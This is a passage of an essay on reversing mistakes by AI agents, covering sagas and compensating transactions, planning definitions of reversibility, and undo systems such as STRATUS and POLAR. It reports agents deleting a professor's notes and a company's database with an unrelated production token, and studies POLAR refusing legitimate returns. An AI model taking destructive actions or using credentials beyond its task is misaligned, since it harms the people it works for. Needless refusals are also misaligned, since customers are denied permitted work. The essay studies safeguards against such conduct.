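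Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes how Claude, asked to renumber pages in November 2026, deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The files were restored from Dropbox, which keeps copies of users' files on its own servers. Deleting files on a computer doesn't purge Dropbox's recoverable copies, but an agent that could also sign in to the Dropbox account and empty its store of deleted files might have removed those too.

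The same difference mattered before anyone ran AI agents on production systems. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a fund with $124 billion in assets whose cloud provider deleted its systems by mistake. The deletion went through even though the fund's data was replicated across regions, and a backup with a different company saved the data. Replication protects against the failure of one data center, but a system that accepts a deletion as valid can apply it to every replica.

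It is less clear how a Swedish television season was lost in October 2026. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) relays a story from the newspaper Aftonbladet. Its unnamed sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, denied that an agent was responsible. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup.

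Either way, nobody recovered the edit. TV4 postponed the premiere to 2027 so that the whole season could be re-edited, which suggests that the raw footage survived. If Aftonbladet's sources are right, the agent could reach the server that held the edit, but this doesn't establish whether it could also reach the backup. If TV4 is right, no agent was involved. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI agents, but it does show that someone has to test that a backup restores, as well as store it safely.

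PocketOS's volume backups and Baude's copies at Dropbox were both undo data, but only the volume backups were lost in the deletion they were needed to reverse. An operator who plans to rely on undo must therefore, before the agent starts, put the undo data where the agent can't change it. That is itself a limit set in advance. It takes much less foresight than a footprint for closing an account, because it can stay the same for every task and doesn't depend on whether a closure includes a refund. But it has to hold for every credential the agent might find, as well as those the operator meant the agent to use. The token that deleted PocketOS's database was unrelated to the agent's task and carried authority over Railway's entire API. Crane later said that the company's own mistake was "having a production key on our computer."

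## Sagas and compensating actions

To cancel the refund in the mistaken account closure, the company needs a compensating action, such as charging the customer 120 euros. Gray's remedy for an underpaid employee was also a compensating action. In 1987 two database researchers built a general method on compensating actions. They were trying to shorten waiting times and were not thinking of outside systems.

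Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, wanted to break up long-lived transactions, which hold on to a database's resources for so long that shorter and more common transactions have to wait. They proposed writing a long transaction as a sequence of smaller ones, with other transactions free to run in between. They called such a sequence a *saga*. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga completes or compensating transactions amend whatever part has already run. If T1 to Tn are the transactions and C1 to Cn their compensating transactions, a saga has two permitted outcomes:

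T1, T2, …, Tn

or, if the saga stops after step j,

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

Sagas shorten waits by giving up isolation. Other programs can use the result of each step before the saga has finished, and the database won't abort those programs if a compensating transaction later changes that result.

When a saga stops partway, the system can run the compensating transactions or try to finish the saga. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the theory by Colombo and Pace, distinguishes *backward recovery*, which returns a system to an earlier correct state before it continues, from *forward recovery*, which corrects the present state and continues from there. If the closure stops because the mail server is down, the company could go forward by sending the email an hour later, or go back by cancelling the closure. Compensation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because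 it cancels earlier steps by adding new ones.

### Closing an account as a saga

The account closure becomes a saga if someone pairs each step with a compensating action:

| Step | Action | Compensating action | What the compensation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Set the balance in row 3388 to 0 | Add 120 to the balance | The old balance |
| T2 | Refund 120 euros to the card | Charge the card 120 euros | Permission to charge the card |
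| T3, T4, T5 | Delete one file each | Upload the file again | A copy from before the deletion |
| T6 | Email the customer | Send a correction | The address and the text of the first email |

Each of the three deletions needs its own step. Colombo and Pace explain that a compensation reverses a completed step and is not meant to repair one that failed halfway. This is not a problem inside a database, because each step is a transaction. A third-party storage service may not offer that protection, so a single step that deleted three files could stop after the second.

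Software that runs the saga goes through a cycle that Colombo and Pace describe for compensations in general:

1. A programmer specifies which compensation belongs to which step.
2. When a step completes, the software *installs* its compensation, which means storing it for possible use.
3. If a later step fails, the software runs the installed compensations.
4. If a compensation fails too, the software may have to call in a person.
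5. If every step succeeds, the software discards the compensations.

If the mail service rejects the email in T6, the software uploads the three files, charges the card and adds 120 to the balance. It usually undoes steps in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Colombo and Pace use the example of an online bookshop that takes books out of its stock count and then packs them. If the order fails, the shop has to unpack the books before it raises the count again. If the unpacking fails, raising the count makes no sense, since the books are still in a parcel.

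The last step of the cycle is a problem for the company because all six steps succeeded when the agent closed the wrong account. The software would therefore have discarded the compensations just before somebody needed them. A saga protects against a task that stops partway, but the agent completed the wrong task. To cover that kind of mistake, the operator has to keep the compensations until someone has checked the result, which some of the formal models in the survey allow. But the longer the check takes, the more likely it is that other people and programs have already acted on what the agent did.

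### When others have acted in between

An account holds 100 euros and receives 50 by mistake. Before anyone notices, the account holder withdraws 120, leaving 30. A program could restore the old balance of 100, which would erase the withdrawal from the account even though the cash is gone. It could instead subtract the mistaken 50, which would leave the balance at minus 20.

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, studied how to undo a transaction without aborting the other transactions it has affected. As Colombo and Pace summarize the criterion, a compensation is correct if the *dependent* transactions, those that use values the original transaction can write, have the same outcome as if the original had never run.

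Let T be the mistaken transaction, C its compensation and D everything the dependent transactions do in between. With a semicolon for "followed by," the criterion is

T; D; C has the same result as D alone.

Two conditions are enough to guarantee this. One is that C cancels T exactly when nothing happens in between. The other is that C *commutes* with D, which means that running them in either order gives the same result. Then

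T; D; C = T; C; D = D.

The first equality swaps C and D, and the second drops T and C because they cancel. If both conditions hold, a late compensation has the same effect as an immediate one.

Restoring 100 does not commute with a withdrawal, because it overwrites whatever the withdrawal did. Subtracting 50 commutes with subtracting 120, but only if the bank subtracts the 120 whatever the balance is. Without the mistaken deposit, the account holder would have asked for 120 from an account with 100 in it, so the right answer depends on the bank's policy on overdrafts:

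| Course of events | Final balance | Cash paid out |
|---|---|---|
| No mistaken deposit, bank allows the overdraft | −20 | 120 |
| No mistaken deposit, bank refuses the withdrawal | 100 | 0 |
| Mistaken deposit, withdrawal, then restore 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Mistaken deposit, withdrawal, then subtract 50 | −20 | 120 |

If the bank allows overdrafts, subtracting 50 is correct, even though the resulting balance of minus 20 looks like an error. If it refuses them, the withdrawal is the operation "subtract 120 if the balance is at least 120," which doesn't commute with subtracting 50. Neither repair then gives the right outcome, and no other change to the balance could, because the mistake let 120 euros leave the bank. Restoring 100 gives the right balance but costs the bank 120 euros. Subtracting 50 keeps the accounts accurate but leaves an overdraft the bank would never have granted. The bank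 could also take the remaining 30 and bill the account holder for the other 20. Every option leaves some *residue*, meaning something that remains changed after the undo.

Subtracting the original amount can leave the wrong balance even if nobody withdraws anything. Suppose the bank pays 1 percent interest while the mistaken 50 is in the account. The balance goes from 150 to 151.50, and subtracting 50 leaves 101.50, although the account should hold 101. The compensating action has to subtract 50.50, so whoever writes it has to know about the interest.

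The same difficulty arises with row 3388. Adding 120 is right if other programs have only added or subtracted fixed amounts since the closure. If a clerk has meanwhile set the balance to 150 without looking at the old value, adding 120 produces 270, and the company should have left the row alone. If the nightly program has read the 0 and ended the customer's subscription, correcting the balance won't restore the subscription. The compensation must also restart it, so its author has to know that the nightly program exists. Undoing mistakes was meant to spare the operator this foresight, but it only postpones the work. After a mistake, the company can look up which programs have since read the row instead of predicting this before every task, but only if it records reads as well as writes.

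### Rival definitions of a correct compensation

Colombo and Pace found no accepted standard theory of compensation, and the definitions they compare can disagree about the same repair.

The strictest definition of a compensation, as a perfect inverse, comes from cCSP, a formal language for describing processes with compensations. In cCSP, a process that fails and compensates must be equivalent to one that does nothing. The proof of this equivalence assumes that every compensation exactly cancels its step and that compensations don't interfere with one another. Colombo and Pace note that perfect compensations are rare in practice. The assumption is used only to check that the language runs compensations in the right order.

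In 2008, Caires and colleagues weakened this requirement so that the state after the compensation only has to be equivalent to the original one. Whoever does the verification chooses what counts as equivalent. For example, a refund of 120 euros is fully reversed by a later charge of 120 euros if equivalence means having the same balance, but not if it means having the same bank statement, because the statement has two new lines. Colombo and Pace similarly observe that, even without fees, an account that sends money and gets it back is distinguishable from one that took no part in a transfer.

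Under Korth and colleagues' criterion, an effect that remains after compensation is acceptable if it makes no difference to any dependent transaction. Two extra lines on a statement therefore count as harmless unless a program uses them, for example to calculate a credit score.

Whether the correction compensates for the closure email depends on the definition. Under the perfect-inverse definition it fails, because the customer now has two emails. Under the relaxed one it succeeds only if the company decides that emails in an inbox don't count as part of the state. If the criterion of Korth and colleagues is extended to cover people as well as transactions, the correction succeeds if the customer hadn't opened the first email when it arrived, but not if they had already acted on that email by signing up with a competitor. This last criterion seems closest to what an operator cares about,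 but it is also the hardest to check, because the operator can't see what the customer did.

All of these definitions assume that the compensations succeed. Li and colleagues, whose 2008 work also appears in the survey, allow for failure by labelling each step as successful, aborted, failed, compensated or half-compensated. The designer then lists the acceptable combinations. For the account closure, the company might accept a failed email with everything else compensated, but reject any outcome in which the files are gone and the account is still open. Such a list limits the outcomes but lets the agent choose how to reach them. However, someone has to know the possible steps in advance, and an AI agent often makes them up as it goes.

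### What a compensating action needs

A compensating action also changes things, so it has its own footprint. The footprint for closing the account of customer 2041 allowed refunds to the card on record and one email. Suppose the agent closes that account, but the customer had asked only for a pause. To undo the closure, the company has to charge the card and send a second email, and the footprint allows neither. An operator who wants both a declared footprint and the ability to compensate must therefore permit more than the task requires. In this case the extra permission is more dangerous than the original one, because it lets the agent charge customers as well as refund them. Running the compensations in a separate program with its own credentials would reduce that risk.

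Compensation may also take more work than the step it cancels. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the compensation puts the books back in stock and also emails the customer to explain. A company that has shipped goods to the wrong address has to book a return shipment and then a new delivery.

The right compensation may depend on how far the work has progressed. If a customer cancels an order after the bookshop has arranged the shipment, the shop checks whether it can still stop the parcel. If it can, it does so, tells the customer and perhaps charges a fee. If it can't, it can only offer an apology. A compensation like this is a small program with branches, and any of them can fail. The card in T2 may have expired, or the customer may dispute the charge. Formal models differ on whether a compensation should have compensations of its own. Colombo and Pace say that real cases rarely need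 them, and in their example a failed compensation goes to a human operator. If a reply is lost, the software may try to compensate a refund that never took place. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents on faults of this type.

Like a rollback, many compensations need a value from before the change. *EVOUNDO* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that modify their own prompts, tools and settings. In its simplest example, an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Before the change, something has to save the old value and record whether the setting existed, because if it didn't, the correct undo is to delete it. The file deletions in the account closure are an extreme case, since the value to save is the entire file.

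Language models often fail to write a reliable undo. For each of 600 tasks, Sah and colleagues asked a model for a modification, a program to save the values needed to undo it, and a program to restore them. They then ran the change and its undo from a range of starting states, including some that the model hadn't seen. Of the 600 modifications, 122 did not do their job. Of the 478 that did, 281 could be undone and 197, about two in five, failed the recovery test.

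Most of those failures had more to do with the undo operations available to the model than with the model itself. Sah and colleagues wrote a program with privileged knowledge of each task, and it could recover only 48 of the 197 with the basic set of operations. It could recover 191 after they added more operations, including ones for files, network connections and ordered lists. The model at first repaired none of the 48 that the basic set could handle, but it repaired 38 once the feedback showed exactly which values were still wrong. An operator who wants agents to write their own compensations therefore has to supply a good set of undo operations and a test that reports errors precisely.

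The test requires each modification to declare its footprint in an *effect contract*, a list of the things it affects. The software separately records what the modification did and rejects it if the record contains anything outside the contract. It also applies the frame condition, requiring everything outside the contract to have exactly the same value after the undo as before the change. In one trial the researchers removed entries from 300 contracts, and the software caught every omission without raising a false alarm on 300 complete ones. The footprint and the undo complement each other here, and the footprint takes little effort to produce because software can infer it from the modification. But the method works only where software can inspect all the relevant state before and after. EvoUndo covers an agent's own settings, files and connections, and the company can't inspect a customer's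 inbox or bank account in the same way.

### Compensation in agent systems

There is little research on undoing changes made by AI agents. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents whose stored information persists between sessions. They found much more work on accumulating and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability." The survey doesn't claim to be exhaustive and covers more than compensation, but it suggests that few agent systems have a tested way to reverse their actions.

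One that tries is SagaLLM, which Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, designed as a layer between an application and a group of language-model agents. For each operation it records the inputs, the outputs, the agent's reasons and the compensating action. It keeps these records outside the models' context, because models tend to lose track of earlier details in long conversations. It also maintains a *dependency graph*, a set of entries of the form

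(oi, oj, cij), meaning that operation oj depends on operation oi under condition cij.

Chang and Geng illustrate the design with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The agents book a flight, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home, for at most 5,000 dollars. If the Cologne hotel is full, an ordinary saga would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, in that order. With a dependency graph, the software can look for the bookings that the change affects, and the agents can replan only that part of the trip. Keeping the other bookings can save money, because the compensating action for the flight is to cancel it "with applicable fees," and every fee leaves less for the new plan.

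The paper's tests provide little evidence about whether this works. In March 2025 Chang and Geng used four planning problems, about a family dinner and a wedding, to compare SagaLLM with four language models working alone. In one wedding problem, an accident at one o'clock triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1, one of the models, produced a new schedule in which a driver named Pat sets off for the airport just after one, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. Such errors are a danger for compensation, because an agent that loses track of what has happened cannot identify which actions to cancel. SagaLLM directly addresses this problem by keeping an external record of what has happened.

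Chang and Geng conclude that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, though OpenAI's o1 also produced a schedule that got everyone to the wedding on time. They present the results as worked examples, without success rates. In these tests, "compensation" meant revising a schedule. Nobody booked or cancelled a real hotel, so no outside party could refuse, charge a fee or act in the meantime. The tests support keeping a record of completed actions outside the model, but they don't show that agents can reverse such actions in other people's systems.

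Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tested undo on running software. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair failures in cloud systems, such as a service that sends its requests to the wrong network port. The agents that detect and diagnose a failure can only read. A mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them if they don't help. To decide whether they helped, the system computes a severity score:

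severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service commitments + w3 × unhealthy machines,

where the w's are positive weights and a total outage counts as infinitely severe. An attempt at a repair then goes as follows:

1. The mitigation agent takes a lock that stops other agents from making changes, and records the current state.
2. It runs at most 20 commands. For each change, the software puts the earlier state of the affected object on a stack.
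3. If the system is still running and the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent works through the stack from the most recent entry to the oldest and returns each object to its recorded state.

Step 4 is simpler than it would be in most systems because the agents work on Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running cloud software. An operator gives Kubernetes a description of the desired state, and the platform keeps adjusting the system until it matches. To undo most changes, the undo agent only has to resubmit the old description, which it does mechanically, without a model having to invent a compensation for each command.

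Chen and colleagues prove that, between attempts, the severity never exceeds its level when the failure was first detected. They call this property *transactional no-regression*. The proof is a short induction. Reading changes nothing, a successful attempt leaves the severity no higher than it was before, and a failed attempt returns the system to exactly the state where it started. So if the severity is at or below its original level before any of these events, it still is afterwards.

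The guarantee holds only if an undo restores the earlier state exactly, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems. It also doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. In one of their examples, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. Chen and colleagues call the values in between "hidden" because the other agents don't see them, but anyone using the service at the time would notice the problem. The severity score also doesn't reflect all damage. If a command deleted old customer records without setting off an alert, the score would stay the same and step 3 would keep the deletion.

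Restoring old values is safe as long as nobody else changes the object during an attempt. The lock prevents such changes by STRATUS's own agents, but the design has no other control over simultaneous changes. If an engineer adjusted the same object by hand, an undo could erase the adjustment, just as restoring the bank balance to 100 erased the withdrawal.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and also ran it with parts switched off. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, it solved the following numbers of repair problems:

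| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed attempt, then retry | 9 | 9 |
| Retry without undoing | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped very little unless the agents first undid the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to failed repairs causing damage that makes the next repair harder. On ITBench, undo did not change the number of problems solved. In eight of its problems the agents could clear the fault by restarting the failed components, so they had less need for risky changes. Both sets are small and GPT-4o is an old model, but the contrast is plausible, since undo helps most when a failed attempt leaves damage behind. It is uncertain whether the gain carries over to real operations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that lists STRATUS among its examples, notes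 that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

STRATUS also depends on limits set in advance. The software allows an action only if it has an undo. It stops agents from deleting a *namespace*, a container for a group of resources, and can move a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not catch every destructive command. Like the protection of undo data, these rules can stay the same for every task, but someone still has to decide, before the agents start, which commands they can reverse.

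## When an action counts as reversible

STRATUS lets its agents run a command only if the software can undo it, so someone has to decide which commands can be undone. Automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal, defines an action as reversible in a state if some later sequence of actions restores that state.

### The planning definition

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, give the definition in STRIPS, a simple notation in which a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can run, and it deletes some facts and adds others:

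state after = (state before, minus the deleted facts) plus the added facts.

Every fact that the action doesn't mention stays as it was, so the notation has the frame condition built in.

Three facts are enough to describe the email in the account closure:

- *outbox*: the email is waiting in the company's outbox;
- *inbox*: the email is in the customer's inbox;
- *recallable*: the mail service will still withdraw the email on request.

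Suppose there are two actions:

| Action | Requires | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send | outbox | outbox | inbox |
| Recall | inbox, recallable | inbox | outbox |

The same action can be reversible in one state and irreversible in another. If the company starts from {outbox, recallable}, sending leads to {inbox, recallable}, and recalling leads back to {outbox, recallable}, so sending is reversible. If the company starts from {outbox}, sending leads to {inbox}, where neither sending nor recalling can run, so sending is irreversible.

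*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) defines two stricter requirements. An action is *universally* reversible if it can be reversed in every state where it can run. Sending an email is not, because it can be reversed only while the email is recallable. An action is *uniformly* reversible if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it in all the states under consideration.

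The agent's change to the billing row illustrates the difference. "Set the balance to 0" leaves the same row whether the balance was 120 or 75. The action is reversible in both cases, because a later "set the balance to 120" or "set the balance to 75" restores the earlier state, but no single instruction works for both. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, proves that this problem arises whenever an action overwrites a value that its preconditions don't fix. Several earlier states then lead to the same state, and a procedure that uses only the present state can't reliably restore the right one.

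A database log solves this by keeping the old balance of 120 after the row is overwritten. Without the log, the action still counts as reversible under the plain definition, because some sequence would restore the old balance, even though nobody knows which one. An operator who calls an action reversible should therefore mean that someone will have the information to reverse it, which is a stricter condition than the plain definition.

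### Actions with uncertain results

The definition so far assumes that each action has one known result, but a refund or a file upload may fail. Med and colleagues extended the definition to actions with several possible results. An action is *weakly* reversible if, after each possible result, some sequence of events leads back to the original state. It is *strongly* reversible if a policy (a rule that assigns actions to states) guarantees the return.

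In one example, someone airs a room by opening a window and a door, and later wants both closed. Closing the window may break it, and a broken window can't be repaired, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window can't break once the door is closed, airing the room is strongly reversible, because a policy can close the door first and then the window.

The guarantee allows for repeated attempts. It assumes *fairness*, meaning that an action repeated often enough will eventually produce each of its possible results. For example, a coin that showed heads before a toss can be returned to heads by tossing it until heads comes up. The assumption is reasonable for coins and for a network that occasionally drops a request, but not for a bank that declines a charge because the card has expired, since the bank will decline it every time.

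How hard it is to compute an answer depends on the version of the question. Faber and colleagues report the result in the table's first row, and Med, Morak and colleagues (2025), in *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, report or prove the others:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does one reasonably short sequence undo the action in every state? | NP-complete |
| Is an action with a certain result reversible in a given set of states? | PSPACE-complete |
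| Is an action with uncertain results weakly reversible? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible by one policy for all the states? | At least as hard as EXPTIME, at most NEXPTIME |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly but may take a very long time to find one. PSPACE-complete problems, which include planning, are at least as hard. EXPTIME-complete problems provably take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem description in the worst case.

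Typical problems may be easier than the worst case. Med and colleagues also devised simpler tests that are sometimes inconclusive, and ran them on 20 standard planning problems. Each test took less than a fifth of a second on average, but in the average problem they left about 32 percent of the actions undecided. For AI agents, missing information is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. All these methods need a complete list of the relevant facts and actions, and nobody has such a list for a customer's inbox or another company's servers.

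### The cost of getting back

An action may be reversible but cost too much to be worth undoing. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds costs to the weak and strong definitions. The *weak budget* is the lowest possible cost of returning from whichever result of the action is most expensive to undo. The *strong budget* is the most that a guaranteed return can cost, however the steps along the way turn out.

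They illustrate the two with a shopping agent that has an item in its cart and places the order. Every step costs 1, except that returning a shipped item costs 10. Undoing the order means getting the item back into the cart:

- If the order hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart, which costs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
- If it has shipped, the agent returns the item, searches and adds, which costs 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.

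The weak budget is therefore 12. The strategy described has no finite worst-case cost, because the item may become unavailable just as the agent adds it, so the agent has to search again, and this can happen any number of times. Ordering is still strongly reversible, because the agent will eventually succeed under the fairness assumption. Adding an item to the cart, by contrast, can always be undone in one step.

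Canonaco and colleagues applied their methods to 1,871 actions from the same 20 planning problems and found a possible way back from every result for 900 of them. For 383 of the 900, they found a guaranteed return and a limit on its cost. For another 506, they found a guaranteed return with no limit on its cost, but 504 of these came from a single problem about air travel, so the totals can't be used to estimate how common unlimited costs are among real tools. Of the remaining actions, 158 were irreversible and 813 were left unclassified. The researchers suggest that an agent consider asking a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable strong budget.

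### What the verdict depends on

We can add a fourth fact to the email example, *informed*, which is true once the customer has read that the account is closed. If the customer opens the email before the company recalls it, the recall leads to {outbox, recallable, informed}. This state matches the starting state on the original three facts but differs on the fourth, and no available action deletes *informed*.

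A planner could account for the customer's behavior by giving "send" two possible results, depending on whether the customer reads the email in time. If they do, there is no way back, so by the formal definition sending is not even weakly reversible, however rarely customers open their email that quickly.

Whether an action counts as reversible therefore depends on the vocabulary used to compare the state before the action with the state after it is undone. This brings back the frame problem. STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the facts its description mentions, but that rule covers only facts the vocabulary can express. If whoever wrote the vocabulary forgot that customers read their email, the comparison will show no difference and sending an email will look reversible. Anyone who declares the footprint of closing an account has to foresee which of its effects will matter, and so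 does anyone who classifies the closure as reversible.

Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021) prove in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* that if an action is irreversible in a description that leaves out some facts, it is also irreversible in the full description. This holds provided that the rough description includes every action that could serve as the way back. An action that looks reversible in the rough description, however, may prove irreversible when more facts are added. In their example, a truck drives from A to B along a one-way road and can return through C. If trucks may enter only unoccupied places, the truck can return this way only when C is free, and a description that leaves out which places are occupied would miss the problem.

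Whether an action is reversible depends on who is trying to reverse it, because different parties have different actions available. When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, neither the agent nor PocketOS could restore the latest data, but Railway, the hosting provider, could. If only the company's mail administrator can recall an email, sending one is reversible for the company but not for an agent working alone at night. An operator who relies on the provider to reverse an action may find that the provider refuses or takes several days.

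Reversibility also depends on time, but the planning definition ignores time and assumes that nothing else happens between an action and its reversal. In practice, *recallable* becomes false after a while even if nobody does anything. For example, a deleted Railway volume can be recovered for two days, after which the deletion is irreversible. A useful reversibility class therefore needs a time limit, which the operator can compare with how long it usually takes to notice a mistake. A wrongly closed account may go unnoticed until the customer complains.

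Finally, someone has to set the acceptable cost. The shopping agent's order is weakly reversible with a budget of 12 but not with a budget of 11. The calculation may also leave out other people's losses. If a company cancels an order that a supplier has already packed, the supplier's wasted work won't count against the company's budget unless the supplier charges for it.

### Classes and ratios for agent tools

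Several researchers have tried to give each of an agent's actions a class before it runs. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, are interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working. They use four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions don't change the outside world, such as reading a file. (Programmers normally use the word for any action that has no further effect when repeated, which also covers setting a balance to 0.)
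- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, such as setting and unsetting a flag.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable. Examples are booking a ticket, which someone can cancel for a fee, and sending an email, which someone can correct with another.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation or only a prohibitively expensive one. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

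The paper's central result is that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility." If a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, no planning method can avoid the need to compensate for that action. If the instruction conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy it. Both statements follow from the definitions of the classes, so their usefulness depends on whether actions are classed correctly. Classing email as compensable, for instance, assumes that a correction will be acceptable, whatever the customer did after reading the first message.

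Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio* for a task:

ratio = number of idempotent or reversible tools ÷ number of available tools.

Suppose the agent closing the account has six tools, which search for customers, read a row, change a row, make refunds, delete files and send email. The first three count toward the ratio if the database keeps old values. Deleting files counts only if the company has copies, so the same six tools then have a ratio of 4/6 with copies and 3/6 without.

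The paper next extends the ratio from tools to calls, stating that in a run of n actions, the expected number with an unavoidable cost is at least (1 − ratio) × n. This doesn't follow from the definition. With copies of the files, an account closure takes eight calls, and two of them, the refund and the email, have an unavoidable cost if they are mistaken. If the agent makes 12 extra searches before it starts, n rises to 20 and the formula gives at least 6.7, but the number of such calls is still two. The formula would work if the agent used all its tools equally often. Agents usually look things up far more often than they send email, so the ratio is a weak guide to how many calls in a task will have an unavoidable cost.

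The experiments test a different part of the proposal, a method for revising a task partway through. When the user changes an instruction, the method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it, undoes the work from that point and replans. In 1,008 runs of simulated tasks such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model, Zhai and colleagues compared it with the alternatives:

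| Response to the changed instruction | Quality (1 to 5) | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Undo from the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

Selective undo saved a lot of work with almost no loss of quality. Its advantage over undoing nothing was modest, and with GPT-4o-mini it was only 0.03 points. The simulated tools came with correct class labels, so the experiment did not test whether anyone can label real tools correctly.

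### POLAR's check before each call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, do write the labels themselves. POLAR is a program that looks for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it, and refuses the change if it finds no good one. An expert first describes every tool that can change something. POLAR then scores a call from the description, where w is the expert's confidence in it, between 0 and 1:

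| The expert's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | w |
| The action can be undone while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for the action, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system, such as an outgoing message | 0 |

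If the undo takes several steps, it gets the score of its worst step, and POLAR refuses anything below 0.80. One irreversible step is therefore enough for a refusal, and an undo with ten small fees scores the same as an undo with one.

The descriptions record distinctions that a quick label would miss. An airline customer who cancels a reservation can book the same flight again, but the new reservation has a new number, so Kang and colleagues class cancellation as compensable. Cancellation would count as exactly reversible if the vocabulary of the descriptions did not include reservation numbers.

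On tau²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, POLAR raised the average task reward, which runs from 0 to 1, in 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of customer service. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. Retail results were mostly worse, and the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges, which the agent can't reverse but which aren't wrong when a customer legitimately asks for them.

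It is also unclear whether the search for an undo caused the gains. In another airline test, the researchers let POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline descriptions contain none, so this version refused almost every change. It improved the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes may simply do better when it makes hardly any. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

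### Tools and calls

POLAR's expert describes tools, but one row of the scoring table depends on the current state. This is hard to avoid, because one call to a tool can be harmless and another disastrous. A file tool may delete a duplicate or the only copy. An email tool may write to a test address or to every customer. A command-line tool can do nearly anything the account's permissions allow, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether "the command line" is reversible.

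Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the specific call, including its arguments and the state in which the agent makes it. An operator who labels whole tools must label each one by either its worst possible call or its usual call. The worst-case label is safe, but it would mark the file tool as irreversible and block the agent from deleting duplicates. The usual-call label would let the agent delete the only copy of a file.

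To classify a deletion as reversible or irreversible, software needs information about whether a copy exists, whether the agent can destroy that copy too, and how long the copy will last. Two calls that are each reversible can also be irreversible together. If a file has one backup, someone can restore a deleted file from the backup, or replace a deleted backup by copying the file. If one agent deletes the file and another deletes the backup, neither remedy is left. The second deletion is irreversible only because of the first, so a check that doesn't account for the first will wrongly classify the second as reversible.

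### How many calls are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Its model Claude then classified each call from its context, including the system prompt and the preceding conversation. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

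That is about 8,000 calls in the sample. The proportion depends on the definition, since Zhai and colleagues would class the same email as compensable. It also depends on what customers were using agents for. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files many times before it does anything that others can see, and sampling by call gives such long tasks extra weight. A larger share of agents in sales or finance could raise the proportion. The figure covers only one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and the classification didn't separate real use from tests.

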